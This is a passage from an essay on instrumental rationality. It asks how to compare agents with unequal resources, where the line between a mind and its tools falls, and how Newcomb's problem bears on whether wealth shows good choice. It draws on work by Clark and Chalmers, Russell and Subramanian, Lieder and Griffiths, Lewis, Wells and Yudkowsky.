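An agent that gains options in this sense and chooses perfectly can't end up worse off, but it may end up no better off if it doesn't want any of the new options. Tarsney therefore defines a stronger relation, in which the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, so that an agent with any preferences does strictly better with the larger set. Money, energy and computing power may come close to this, because they help with almost any goal. But Tarsney concedes that real options rarely if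 ever satisfy either relation, since most choices open some possibilities and close others. For example, if Ben could join a savings scheme for people on low incomes and Anna couldn't, her options would not include all of his.

A looser comparison ignores which outcomes are on offer. By this standard, a choice among three concerts is richer than a choice between two films, because if we relabeled the films as concerts, both would be on the longer list. Somebody who loves films would still prefer the choice between films. Tarsney shows only that an agent with randomly chosen goals is at least as likely to prefer the richer set as the other set.

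He also proves that no ranking of all possible positions can guarantee even that much. Which position is richer can depend on whether the agent is easy or hard to please. For example, if there are four possible outcomes, one position might let the agent rule out any one of them and get each of the other three with a probability of one third. Another might let it raise the probability of one outcome to one half, with each of the others at one sixth. An agent that is content with everything except one disaster prefers the first position, because in the second the disaster would still have a probability of one sixth. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, where it can get that outcome with a probability of one half instead of one third.

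Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, get a complete ranking of positions by assuming how likely each goal is. They define an agent's power in a position as the value it could achieve there if it acted perfectly, averaged over many possible goals. If the value of each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, a position that leads to a single outcome has a power of 1/2, one with a choice of two outcomes has a power of 2/3, and one with a choice of *n* has a power of *n*/(*n* + 1). Ben, who can reach four balances, therefore has a power of 0.80, and Anna, who can reach sixteen, has a power of 0.94. This gap is much smaller than the one in their maximum optimization power, which is 2 bits for Ben and 4 for Anna.

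The figures depend on the assumed goals. As Turner and colleagues point out, if the only goal is to reach a particular dead end, an agent has the greatest possible power when it is stuck there. Averaging over goals makes sense for an agent whose goals are unknown, but Anna and Ben both want as much money as possible. Anna can reach at most $1,080,000 and Ben $1,060, and the number of smaller balances they could have had instead doesn't matter for that goal.

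## Where the agent ends and its resources begin

Every correction so far relies on a distinction between the agent and its resources. Dividing a result by resources requires deciding what counts as a resource. Farrell's frontier requires a list of inputs. Regret requires a list of the options open to the agent, which means deciding which obstacles limited the agent and which were the agent's own failings. Anna's million is clearly a resource, but a calculator, a good memory and a habit of procrastinating are harder to classify.

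In 2013, LessWrong readers debated whether depositing $10,000 in someone's bank account would make that person more instrumentally rational, since money helps with so many goals. One reader said it wouldn't, because rationality has to be "systematic and agent-internal", but later conceded that this was too quick. Someone who always uses money well will achieve their goals more consistently with more of it. Denying that this person has become more rational means that only some causes of success count. The reader suggested counting only cognitive algorithms, the procedures by which a person thinks and decides, but this requires an explanation of why having money isn't a cognitive algorithm.

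### The skull

The same reader was unsatisfied with the obvious explanation, that money lies outside the skull, and imagined a species that trades by exchanging memorised passcodes. All of its wealth is in somebody's head, yet an heir who has learned a long list of codes from her parents is no better at making decisions than Anna. A calculator presents the opposite difficulty. It is outside the head, but if a person starts making better economic decisions by relying on one, part of the improvement is plausibly in the calculator.

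In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that if something outside the head does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened inside, then it is part of the person's thinking. This general principle covers the calculator. One of their examples is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players often press a button to turn a shape and find out whether it will fit. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. If a brain implant turned the shape as fast as the button does, we would call that thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

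Clark and Chalmers extend their argument about cognitive processing to beliefs. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address of the Museum of Modern Art in it, while Inga remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did. The philosopher Brie Gertler treats the argument about beliefs as separate and more contentious. The argument about processing is enough to cast doubt on the skull as a boundary.

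Clark and Chalmers classify things by the role they play, not by their location. Their approach also suggests treating the passcodes as money, because a passcode plays that role wherever its owner keeps it.

### What helps someone decide

Another participant in the 2013 exchange proposed a line based on such a role. The participant argued that money isn't a cognitive algorithm because it gives a person better options without helping them decide what to do. This line sorts the passcodes and the calculator correctly, and it fits the choice reading.

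The participant noticed, though, that people can spend money on a calculator or on nootropics, drugs meant to improve thinking, and might then be said to have bought some instrumental rationality. They can also buy advice. Clark and Chalmers allow that a person's secretary, accountant or collaborator could hold some of that person's beliefs, given enough trust, reliance and access.

Suppose Anna and Ben can each pick the better of two products nine times in ten without help. Anna then hires an adviser who is never wrong, for $5,000 a year. If the adviser is a resource, Anna and Ben are still equally good at choosing, and Anna has better help. If the adviser is part of Anna's mind, she now picks the better product every time, and she bought the improvement with her inheritance. Ben can't afford the same improvement, because the fee is five times everything he owns.

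We could exclude the adviser from the score by judging only Anna's decision to hire him. If she would otherwise have stayed in the 2 percent account, he raises her gain from $20,000 to $75,000 after his fee, so hiring him was a good decision. Ben was equally right not to hire him. This works well for advisers, but the same reasoning applies to calculators, notebooks and paid lessons in arithmetic. If we exclude everything a person once decided to acquire, very little remains of what they use to make decisions.

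### One payment or a steady income

The reader who had imagined the passcodes also considered whether the difference is that a payment happens once, while a person can use an algorithm repeatedly. If someone found a way to get a steady paycheck and reliably used the money to get what they wanted, this reader would find it much harder to deny that the person and the money together had better algorithms. Biochemistry raises a similar problem. Genes affect how a brain works, and a daily dose of nootropics might too, so it is hard to say why only the genes' effects should count as internal.

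Clark and Chalmers would also hesitate to attribute a standing belief to someone who consulted a guidebook only once. Otto qualifies because he uses the notebook constantly, can consult it easily, and automatically trusts what it says. It doesn't matter that he can't read it in the dark, since Inga can't use her memory when she is asleep.

Reliability is a sensible condition for tools, but it doesn't exclude an inheritance. Even at a 2 percent return, Anna's million pays her $20,000 every year. By this test, the safer a fortune is, the stronger the case for counting it as part of its owner, so an heir with a permanent endowment has become more rational, while someone who wins a prize and spends it within a month was merely lucky.

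If something counted as part of Anna only when it was reliable and helped her decide, her money would be excluded, but an adviser she employs for life would not. The reader who had tried hardest to find a boundary eventually wrote, "I despair of drawing clear lines on the issue."

### Strength, self-control and knowledge

Drawing the line around the whole body would exclude calculators and advisers but include muscles. A LessWrong commenter asked whether anyone would accept that, all else equal, a stronger person is necessarily more rational. Another replied that nobody has to, because rationality was never defined as winning. A reader of Muehlhauser's post preferred to draw the line around the brain, so that a better intuitive grasp of probability would count toward rationality but strength and wealth would not. But the brain also controls reflexes, which can help a goalkeeper save penalties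 without improving his decisions.

Self-control is a more serious problem for this line. Muehlhauser had listed akrasia, acting against one's own better judgment, alongside lack of money as a reason why a rational person might fail. The reader objected that this draws a line through the middle of the brain, with the person on one side and their akrasia on the other. The reader held that knowing the best thing to do belongs to epistemic rationality, and that instrumental rationality includes actually doing it. Another reader called akrasia a choice, and said people should try to remedy it instead of using it as an excuse. The reply was that several motivational systems drive people's behavior, and only one of them resembles working out how to achieve a goal.

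The disagreement affects regret. Suppose Ben decides to buy the 6 percent product but never gets round to filling in the form, and his $1,000 stays in a drawer all year. His regret is $60 if he could have filled in the form, but zero if his procrastination limits his options in the way his poverty does.

It can also be unclear which ends are the agent's. Wallace (2001) finds it undeniable that people who act against their better judgment (akrasia) can show a kind of instrumental rationality in pursuing ends they don't endorse. A man who has sworn to give up smoking might skillfully plan a midnight trip to buy cigarettes. He chooses his means well if his end is to smoke and badly if it is to quit, so we have to know which end is his before we can say whether the craving is part of him or an obstacle.

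Raemon's definition includes knowledge among a person's starting resources, even though knowledge passes every test so far, since it is in the head, helps with decisions and can be reused. In 2013, the reader who had asked about the $10,000 considered defining instrumental rationality as mental skills that help people achieve their goals. Learning graphic design would then make someone more rational, because a designer can earn money from anywhere. Another participant was happy to accept this for people likely to use the skill.

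A third participant separated general methods from knowledge of particular subjects. Bayes' rule, which specifies how to revise a probability given new evidence, is useful everywhere, while knowing how to play chess is information about one game. On this view, an ideally rational agent would already have the general methods, and deciding whether to learn chess would be a choice like any other.

The choice reading draws a similar line, because it judges people on the evidence they had. Anna didn't make a mistake by putting her money in the account if she had no way of hearing about the 8 percent fund, but she probably did if the fund's brochure lay unopened on her desk. The facts available to her are resources, and how she uses them is up to her. Skills are harder to classify because they combine the two. A strong chess player, for example, remembers thousands of positions and knows how to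 use them.

### The chess world

The reader who drew the line around the brain also imagined a world that respects people only for their chess ratings. Friendships, salaries and everything else there depend on how well a person plays, and that world's equivalent of LessWrong would discuss openings and endgames. The reader thought that better players there would be more rational, because chess skill resides in the brain and a game of chess is a series of choices.

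The argument from choices is the stronger of the two. If height decided every success, the tallest person would win everything without having chosen anything well. If chess decided every success, the champion would win by choosing well, at least at the board, where their moves fall short of the best ones by less than anyone else's. Those would also be the decisions with the most at stake.

But people there still have to decide how long to train, whom to challenge and when to stop. A champion with an exceptional memory might decide all of this badly and still beat a mediocre player who decides it well. Which of them is more rational depends on whether we count the memory as part of the champion or as something the champion started with, like Anna's million. If we give the mediocre player an earpiece connected to Stockfish, that player will make the best moves in the world. If the engine is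 always available and the player always trusts it, Clark and Chalmers's argument suggests that its calculations are part of the player's thinking, even though tournament organisers would call using it cheating.

### The best program for a given machine

The division is clearer in computers, because engineers can change the program without changing the machine. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, uses this division to define a standard of rationality that real agents can meet. Perfect rationality requires the best action at every instant, but working it out takes time. A chess program guaranteed to find the right move might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

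Russell and Subramanian call an agent bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine:

best program for *M* = the program *l* in *L*(*M*) with the highest *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*)

Here *M* is the machine, *L*(*M*) is the set of programs it can run, and *E* is the range of environments the agent may face. *V* is the expected utility of running the program on that machine in those environments. A personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2 to the power of about 67 million different programs. At least one of them must be the best at tournament chess, although nobody knows which.

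This definition treats computing power as a resource rather than as part of the agent. The options are the programs the machine can run, and a program's regret is how much worse it does than the best of them.

Three decision rules from the paper show how the best program depends on the machine. Each rule has a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward from following its advice. The names, the four-second deadline and the faster machine are additions to the paper's example.

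| Rule | Quality | Time on the slow machine | Time on a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 2 seconds | 1 second |
| Medium | 0.5 | 5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Thorough | 0.7 | 7 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

Russell and Subramanian prove that when the deadline is known, the best program runs the highest-quality rule that finishes in time. That is the quick rule on the slow machine and the thorough rule on the fast machine, where using the quick rule would lose 0.5 of the available reward. Copying the slow machine's best program onto the fast machine would therefore produce a bad agent.

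A fast machine that runs the medium rule is in Anna's position. It earns 0.5, which is more than the slow machine can earn by the deadline, but 0.2 short of its own best. The slow machine running the quick rule is in Ben's position, because its result is poor but is the best it can achieve.

The standard also avoids a difficulty with Good's type II rationality, which is that finding the right amount of thought for each decision takes thought too. Russell and Subramanian judge the program by its performance across all the situations it may face, so even the best program can handle a particular case badly. By this standard, Anna's single choice of account is only weak evidence about how she decides in general.

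The division between program and machine is clear because the machine is given in advance. If a program controls a budget and can order a faster processor, ordering one is one of its actions, and a program that never does so may not be the best one. The new processor is a resource that the program earned, like the fortune Carla built from $1,000.

### Applying the standard to people

In *Resource-rational analysis*, the psychologists Lieder and Griffiths (2020) treat the brain as the machine and ways of thinking as its programs. For a given decision, the best way of thinking is the one with the highest expected utility after subtracting the utility lost to the time and mental effort it takes. Suppose someone choosing among seven gambles wants to win at least $5. The second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so they take it without looking at the other five. They may have missed a better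 gamble, but if looking takes enough effort, stopping there was the best way to decide.

Lieder and Griffiths cite Herbert Simon's suggestion that some of a creature's environment may be inside its own body. On this view, part of the mind counts as a resource. Processing speed and working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, limit a thinker much as $1,000 limits Ben. Lieder and Griffiths treat these limits as fixed within an analysis but note that growing up or getting tired can change them. Poverty may change them too, which would make it hard to separate a person's money from their capacity to think.

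In a commentary published with the article, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus call the claim that people make the best use of their brains "meaningless" when taken to its limit, because the brain's architecture constrains whatever the brain does. If every limitation is a resource constraint, nobody ever decides badly. Anna could defend choosing the 2 percent account by saying that she has the kind of brain that picks it. Davis and Marcus add that some limits aren't fixed, since ordinary people can greatly improve their memories with training. They also doubt that people who die taking selfies were making the best use of limited resources.

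Lieder and Griffiths reply that their method is meant to find out how the mind works, not to prove that people are rational. They say researchers should ideally measure a person's limits independently, for example with working memory tests that give people a reason to do their best. They admit that this is difficult, because a bad result can come from a poor strategy, a tight limit or both.

Independent measurement answers much of the objection. If Anna can tell that 8 percent is more than 2 percent in a quiz with a $10 prize, her brain didn't prevent her from doing so with a million dollars at stake. If Ben would have sent off his form that afternoon for a $500 reward, the form was among his options. Sending it may still have been hard for him, so some of his regret might reflect the effort it would have taken.

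Lieder and Griffiths conclude that any assessment of rationality should be relative to a person's own goals, limits and environment, and should state which type of rationality it concerns. They also recommend aids such as navigation systems for people who reach their limits. On their account, a navigation system improves the resources available to a driver, but on Clark and Chalmers's account it may be part of the driver's mind.

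### Drawing the line for a purpose

Perhaps both accounts are right for different purposes. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of agency, the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, depends on a frame of reference that includes a boundary around the agent. They cite the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person depending on what they are doing with it. Similarly, when a program learns with a neural network, which processes information in layers, the boundary can enclose the whole network or only its last few layers. That choice can even affect which behaviour is optimal.

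Where to draw the line between a decision-maker and its resources often depends on the reason for comparing decision-makers. An employer who gives every trader the same software wants to know how well candidates choose without their own software. Someone about to negotiate with Anna should include her adviser, because he will be in the room. A teacher needs to know which weaknesses lessons can correct, so she might count poor self-control as part of the student and slow processing as a limit to work around. These people can agree on all the facts about a person and still draw the line in different places. Clark and Chalmers similarly say that, in intermediate cases, whether someone has a belief may depend on the context in which the question comes up.

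People may draw the line wherever it favours them. Anna's friends can count her adviser as part of her, while Ben's can count him as one of her resources. If the line encloses Anna's entire fortune, we are back to the achievement reading, and if it excludes everything that influenced her decision, she can't make a mistake. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary and leave open which principles should guide it. They mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we should treat a system as an agent when doing so is useful, which could become a rule for picking the frame that predicts or explains the most. But that rule assumes our purpose is to predict or explain, so it doesn't help an employer decide whether a candidate's private adviser gives her an unfair advantage.

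The line between an agent and its resources can therefore depend on the purpose of the comparison, provided that people draw it before they see the results and apply it to everyone they compare. Two people who draw it differently may disagree about who is more rational without either being wrong, which is a problem for anyone who wants a single ranking.

Where we draw the line makes little difference for Anna and Ben, though. Anna picked the 2 percent account without an adviser, so it doesn't matter whether an adviser would count as part of her. If we treat her ignorance of the fund or her reluctance to switch as a limit on her options, we might excuse her choice, but that would only bring her level with Ben. She would come out ahead of him only if we counted the million dollars as part of her.

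## Newcomb's problem: does being richer show that one chose better?

Anna received her million before she chose an account, and not because anyone had predicted her choice. In the thought experiment known as Newcomb's problem, whether a person gets a fortune is also settled before they choose, but it depends on a forecast of their choice. Philosophers disagree about whether the people who leave with more money chose better or merely started with more.

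The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take either the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The day before, a predictor forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, but left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The forecasts are right 99 percent of the time, and the player knows all of this.

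| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, imagines two people who play once a month for many months, each time believing it is their only game. Eva always one-boxes and Casey always two-boxes. Eva averages 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 a month. Casey averages 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

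### Two kinds of expected utility

In Newcomb's problem, the probability of an outcome "if the agent takes the action" can mean two things, and each meaning is the basis of a decision theory. Ahmed (2019) describes both theories informally in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*. According to causal decision theory, a rational agent does whatever she thinks most effectively brings about her ends. According to evidential decision theory, she does whatever is the best evidence that she will get what she wants.

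Let *K* run over the circumstances that the agent's choice can't affect, which here are a full box and an empty one. Then

evidential *EU*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*K* given *a*) × *U*(*a*, *K*)

causal *EU*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*K*) × *U*(*a*, *K*)

In the evidential formula, the probability that the box is full is 99 percent given that the player takes one box and 1 percent given that she takes both. The formula therefore gives the same figures as the long-run averages, $990,000 and $11,000. The causal formula uses a single probability for both options, because taking a box can't change what someone put in it yesterday. If that probability is *p*, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *p* and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is.

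The theories disagree even if the predictor is much less accurate. Evidential decision theory favours one-boxing whenever the forecasts are right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

This matters for the choice reading, under which we judge people by their regret. The causal formula gives Eva a regret of $1,000 and Casey none, while the evidential formula gives Eva none and Casey $979,000. Under both theories we judge people by the options they had, so we can't tell from the choice reading alone which of the two women chose better.

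### The argument from riches

Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, reports that one-boxers taunted two-boxers like him with the question in the title. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes a careful version of the taunt by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price. With the final step written out in full, it runs:

1. One-boxers win more on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see this before choosing.
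3. So two-boxing foreseeably does worse.
4. If everyone knows that one option does better on average, it is irrational to take the other.
5. So two-boxing is irrational.

Two-boxers accept the first three steps and reject the fourth. Wells points out that if "does better on average" just means "has a higher evidential expected utility", the fourth step assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. He thinks one-boxers should present the argument as an inference to the best explanation, in which Eva is much richer than Casey because she decides well. This version at least leaves room for a different explanation of why she is richer.

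The causal theorist's explanation is that Eva nearly always had a million dollars in front of her and Casey almost never did. Lewis says that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million". He quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper's 1978 moral that someone good at predicting behaviour can make irrational people rich by rewarding predicted irrationality. Lewis calls these people "pre-rewarded", because the money comes before the irrational act and the act doesn't cause it.

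Eva usually chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and took the smaller sum, while Casey usually chose between nothing and $1,000 and took the $1,000. The objection to comparing Anna with Ben applies here too, because Eva had better options and ended up richer despite passing over the best of them.

Wells makes the parallel explicit with a game he calls Bluecomb, which has the same boxes as Newcomb's problem, but the million goes to people an observer judges to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and makes $1,000,000. Green takes both and makes $1,000. Nobody would infer from Blue's wealth that leaving $1,000 behind is a good idea. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor scans brains for a property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack, so that this property plays the same role as blue eyes in Bluecomb.

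### Envying a choice

One-boxers reply that Newcomb's problem is different because the agent's own way of deciding determines which options she gets. Blue's eyes and Anna's inheritance have nothing to do with how either of them decides.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, distinguishes rewarding people for their choice from rewarding them for something else. He imagines a being that rewards people for having a certain gene, or for listing their options in English and picking the last in alphabetical order. Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes a person will take, however they decide, so Yudkowsky denies that it favours irrational people. He also warns against saying that people who don't jump off cliffs have an unfair advantage over people who do.

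This is the basis of Yudkowsky's rule against envying someone else's "mere choices". He says that if Casey envies Eva only for the choice she makes, Casey should make that choice too. Muehlhauser later used this rule.

The causal theorist James Joyce had already answered in a 1999 book, in a passage that Yudkowsky reproduces. Joyce's two-boxer, Rachel, admits that she wishes she were the type of person who leaves the $1,000. She wants the one-boxer's options, but she still thinks that taking the $1,000 is right given the options she has.

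Asking what would happen if Ben copied Anna's choice exposed her mistake, and both sides can ask the same question about Casey and Eva. If Casey copies Eva's choice with today's boxes, she will probably go home with nothing. If copying Eva means having been a one-boxer when the predictor made the forecast, Casey will probably go home with a million. The test gives one answer for Anna because Ben's starting money stays the same whatever he chooses, but the answer for Casey depends on whether yesterday's forecast is also treated as fixed.

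The two sides agree about a player who can act before the forecast. Yudkowsky notes that even causal theorists would commit to one-boxing in advance if they could, because the commitment would then cause the predictor to fill the box. They disagree about a player who reaches the boxes without having committed. This disagreement resembles the earlier question of whether to judge Carla and Dan on one year or on their whole lives, except that here the starting date also affects what the player should do.

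Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* describes a version that strengthens the comparison with inheritance. The day before the game, the predictor deposits either the million or nothing in the player's bank account. The player can't check the account and decides only whether to take the $1,000. Leaving it adds nothing to anyone's fortune. The paper is a conversation between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, and even the one-boxer agrees that this game is the same as the original in every relevant way, and she would still leave the $1,000.

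Ahmed also challenges the causal reply by questioning whether two-boxers lacked the opportunity to get a million. In his example, Jones can press M, which pays nothing, or O, which pays $1,000. A brain pattern always occurs before anyone chooses M, and it sometimes occurs before someone chooses O. If a chip detects the pattern, an onlooker arranges for Jones to receive a million whichever button he presses. Jones presses O, the pattern never appears, and he gets $1,000. Ahmed argues that Jones could have had the million, because he could have pressed M and the onlooker had made it impossible to press M without getting the million.

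The argument relies on a view about free will, held by some philosophers, that an onlooker who stands ready to block an outcome removes the opportunity for it. It also requires that Jones was able to press M even though his brain showed no sign of the pattern. A causal theorist can say that Jones was able to press M only in the sense that his past could have been different, and that Ben could have been an heir in the same sense.

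### Transparent boxes and fair problems

One-boxers face their own difficulty if both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor still puts $1 million in the left box only for people it expects to leave the $1,000 behind. In Gallow's version of an argument from Gibbard and Harper, a man named Fred sees the million and takes only that box. Followers of evidential decision theory agree with two-boxers that Fred should have taken the extra $1,000, because he could already see what the boxes held and his choice gave no further evidence about it. Yet people like Fred, who one-box whatever they see, end up far richer than either group.

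Gallow's one-boxer answers that she and Fred faced different choices, because she saw an empty box and he saw a full one. She thinks it is fair to compare people's riches only if they had the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. But she thereby concedes that people can get rich by choosing badly, and that some differences in circumstances excuse a poorer result.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) side with Fred. Their paper, *Functional Decision Theory: A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality*, treats a decision as the output of a procedure that the predictor may also have worked through. On this view, an agent should pick the output that leads to the best results wherever the procedure runs, including in the predictor's forecast. The theory recommends one-boxing whether the box is opaque or transparent, so it avoids the difficulty that Fred poses for the evidential theorist.

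A predictor can make any decision theory look bad by punishing its followers. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, for example, imagines a dinner at which supporters of causal decision theory choose from a five-star menu and supporters of evidential decision theory choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. He says the better meal is obviously no evidence for the causal theory. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases by claiming success only in "fair problems", in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand.

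Schwarz's dinner is unfair by this definition because the menu depends on which theory a guest has endorsed. Anna and Ben's situation is also unfair because their final balances depend on an inheritance as well as on their behaviour. Newcomb's problem is harder to classify. The predictor responds only to what the player will do, which makes the problem fair. But a causal theorist will say that the winnings depend both on what the player does now and on a separate event yesterday, and that dependence on a separate event is what made the comparison with Anna unfair.

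MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares cannot define the class of fair problems precisely or explain why it matters. He also thinks that claiming to do better in the familiar problems begs the question, since each theory does best by its own measure of expected utility. In his view, the claim that followers of a theory "get the most utility" could mean several things, such as that their single acts are best or that their decision procedure would serve an agent best over a lifetime. Which procedure serves best depends on the world, and MacAskill would want his child to follow any other theory in a world that burned followers of functional decision theory at the stake.

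A similar exchange appears in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, on LessWrong. A critic imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in functional decision theory. A defender answers that someone could invent such a government for any theory, which is why people call these problems unfair.

MacAskill's main counterexample can't be dismissed in this way. A player must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn the player to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in the left box because she expected the player to take the right one. If she had expected the player to take the left box, she would not have put a bomb in it. Functional decision theory recommends the left box, because people who would take it nearly always find no bomb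 and save $100. MacAskill thinks that a person who can see the bomb should pay $100 for the right box.

Abram Demski, replying under the essay, accepts the recommendation. He would judge a whole policy by how well it does under the probabilities that held before the predictor acted, and by that standard a player who takes the left box almost never burns. The reply is consistent, but it gives up part of the choice reading, because the player's evidence when she chooses includes a visible bomb.

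### Looking for a game that two-boxers win

Lewis wanted to answer the taunt with a case in which followers of evidential decision theory ended up poor. He tried having the predictor give the million to people whom it expected to make the choice that evidential decision theory calls irrational. But if the predictor announces this policy, making that choice becomes excellent evidence of a million, so evidential decision theory calls it rational. The setup therefore contradicts itself, and Lewis concluded that the argument had reached a "standoff".

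Wells describes a different case, which the philosopher Frank Arntzenius proposed in 2008. The Yankees win 90 percent of their games against the Red Sox. Before each game, a person must either risk $2 to win $1 on the Yankees or risk $1 to win $2 on the Red Sox. Before the person chooses, a perfect predictor announces whether they will win the bet. Someone who follows evidential decision theory bets on the Red Sox whatever the predictor announces. If they hear "you will win", the Red Sox bet pays more, and if they hear "you will lose", it costs less. Always betting on the Red Sox loses 70 cents a game on average, while always betting on the Yankees gains 70 cents.

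Ahmed and Price (2011) object in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"* that this average covers the wrong group of bets. Red Sox bettors do better than Yankees bettors both among people who heard that they would win, gaining $2 rather than $1, and among people who heard that they would lose, losing $1 rather than $2.

A causal theorist can divide Newcomb's players in the same way. Two-boxers win $1,000 more than one-boxers, both among players with a full box and among players with an empty one. Evidential theorists reject this division because the players, unlike the bettors, don't know which group they are in. They want to compare people who have the same evidence, whereas causal theorists want to compare people in the same circumstances.

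### Wells's coin toss

Wells looks for a case in which nobody can complain about unequal circumstances, starting with a simple game. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The player must take the box but can choose to pay either $3,000 or nothing for it. Players who pay nothing gain $1,000 on average, and those who pay $3,000 lose $2,000 on average. Everyone gets the cheque equally often, so anyone who loses money in the long run does so because of their own decisions.

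Wells then adds a predictor and a light. After the coin has settled what is in the box, the predictor forecasts whether the player will pay for the box. It turns the light on if the box holds the cheque and it predicts that the player will take the box free. It leaves the light off if the box holds the invoice and it predicts that the player will pay. In the other two cases, a second coin toss decides whether the light is on. The player can look at the light for free or pay $2,000 to decide without looking.

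Suppose Eva follows evidential decision theory and looks at the light, and the predictor is never wrong. If the light is on and she pays for the box, the predictor must have foreseen that she would. The light would then be off if the box held an invoice, so the box must hold the cheque, and she gains $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000 for certain. If she takes the box free, the light is twice as likely to be on with the cheque as with the invoice, so she expects ⅔ × $6,000 − ⅓ × $4,000, or about $2,667. The same reasoning gives the figures when the light is off.

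| Light | Eva's expectation if she pays $3,000 | Eva's expectation if she takes the box free |
|---|---|---|
| On | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

So Eva pays for the box whatever the light shows. But before looking, she knows that paying loses $2,000 on average, while taking the box free gains $1,000. Her best plan is to pay the $2,000 fee and take the box free without looking, which loses $1,000 on average. Casey, who follows causal decision theory, looks at the light and takes the box free either way, because paying $3,000 for it can't change what it contains. She gains $1,000 on average.

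Eva and Casey both take the box for free, and they get the cheque equally often. The only difference is that Eva pays $2,000 to avoid information she could have had for nothing and ignored. Wells concludes that in this case, being poorer does show that Eva chose badly.

Eva would not need to pay if she could commit herself to looking and then taking the box for free. Her defenders might therefore say that she does worse because she can't commit herself. Wells replies that Casey can't either, so this doesn't explain why Casey does better.

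Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has described any single decision problem in which Wells's claim is true. Ahmed finds four decision problems in the example and argues that Casey's theory does not outperform Eva's in any of them. He also presents a case in which followers of causal decision theory have the same opportunities and end up worse off. According to Weatherson, Ahmed's central complaint is that Eva and Casey aren't in equivalent positions when they decide whether to look, because Eva knows that she will pay for the box if she looks and Casey knows that she won't.

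Looking is therefore worth −$2,000 to Eva and $1,000 to Casey, so Eva picks the better of two bad options. Causal theorists made the same excuse for Casey in Newcomb's problem. In both cases, the poorer woman chose well from a worse set of options, and the set was worse because of how she makes decisions. Weatherson doesn't think evidential theorists can use this excuse without giving up their original argument. Casey and Eva also have different beliefs in Newcomb's problem, since Casey expects an empty box and Eva a full one. If that kind of difference makes a comparison unfair, the comparison in the original argument is unfair as well.

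### Wealth received and wealth created

Most of these arguments try to equalise the players' opportunities before comparing what they won. Gallow's two-boxer tries several ways to do this and gives up on them all. In some games, holding the circumstances fixed while changing how a person chooses means supposing that the predictor is no longer accurate, so the comparison no longer describes the game the person is playing.

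Gallow's two-boxer settles on comparing how much each choice adds to a person's wealth. With a 99 percent predictor, Eva has an average of $991,000 available and takes $990,000, so her choices lose her $1,000 a game. Casey has an average of $11,000 available and takes all of it, so her choices earn her $1,000 a game. The two-boxer compares the million to a businessman's inherited fortune. To judge whether he invested wisely, we ask how much larger or smaller his fortune would be if he had invested differently.

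This measure is close to regret, but it also covers games in which every choice leaves something to regret. Suppose a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time predicts which of two envelopes a player will take. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y, and nothing otherwise. Someone who takes X gets $10 on average and could have had $20 from Y, a loss of $10. Someone who takes Y gets $20 and could have averaged $90 from X, a loss of $70. Gallow's two-boxer therefore says that a rational player takes X.

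People who take Y leave with twice as much money, so the one-boxer calls the advice silly. The two-boxer replies that people who take Y waste a much bigger opportunity. The example shows how far a causal theorist may have to separate rationality from results, though not every causal theorist has to accept the two-boxer's reply. Weatherson counts four families of causal theories that give different advice in games of this kind.

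In Weatherson's own example, followers of Gallow's theory win the game. Only the player sees how a fair coin lands. The player says "up" or "down", and a demon then guesses how the coin landed. The demon has accurately predicted how the player will respond to heads and to tails. The table gives the player's winnings in units of utility.

| Coin and answer | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
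|---|---|---|
| Heads, "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "down" | 0 | 44 |

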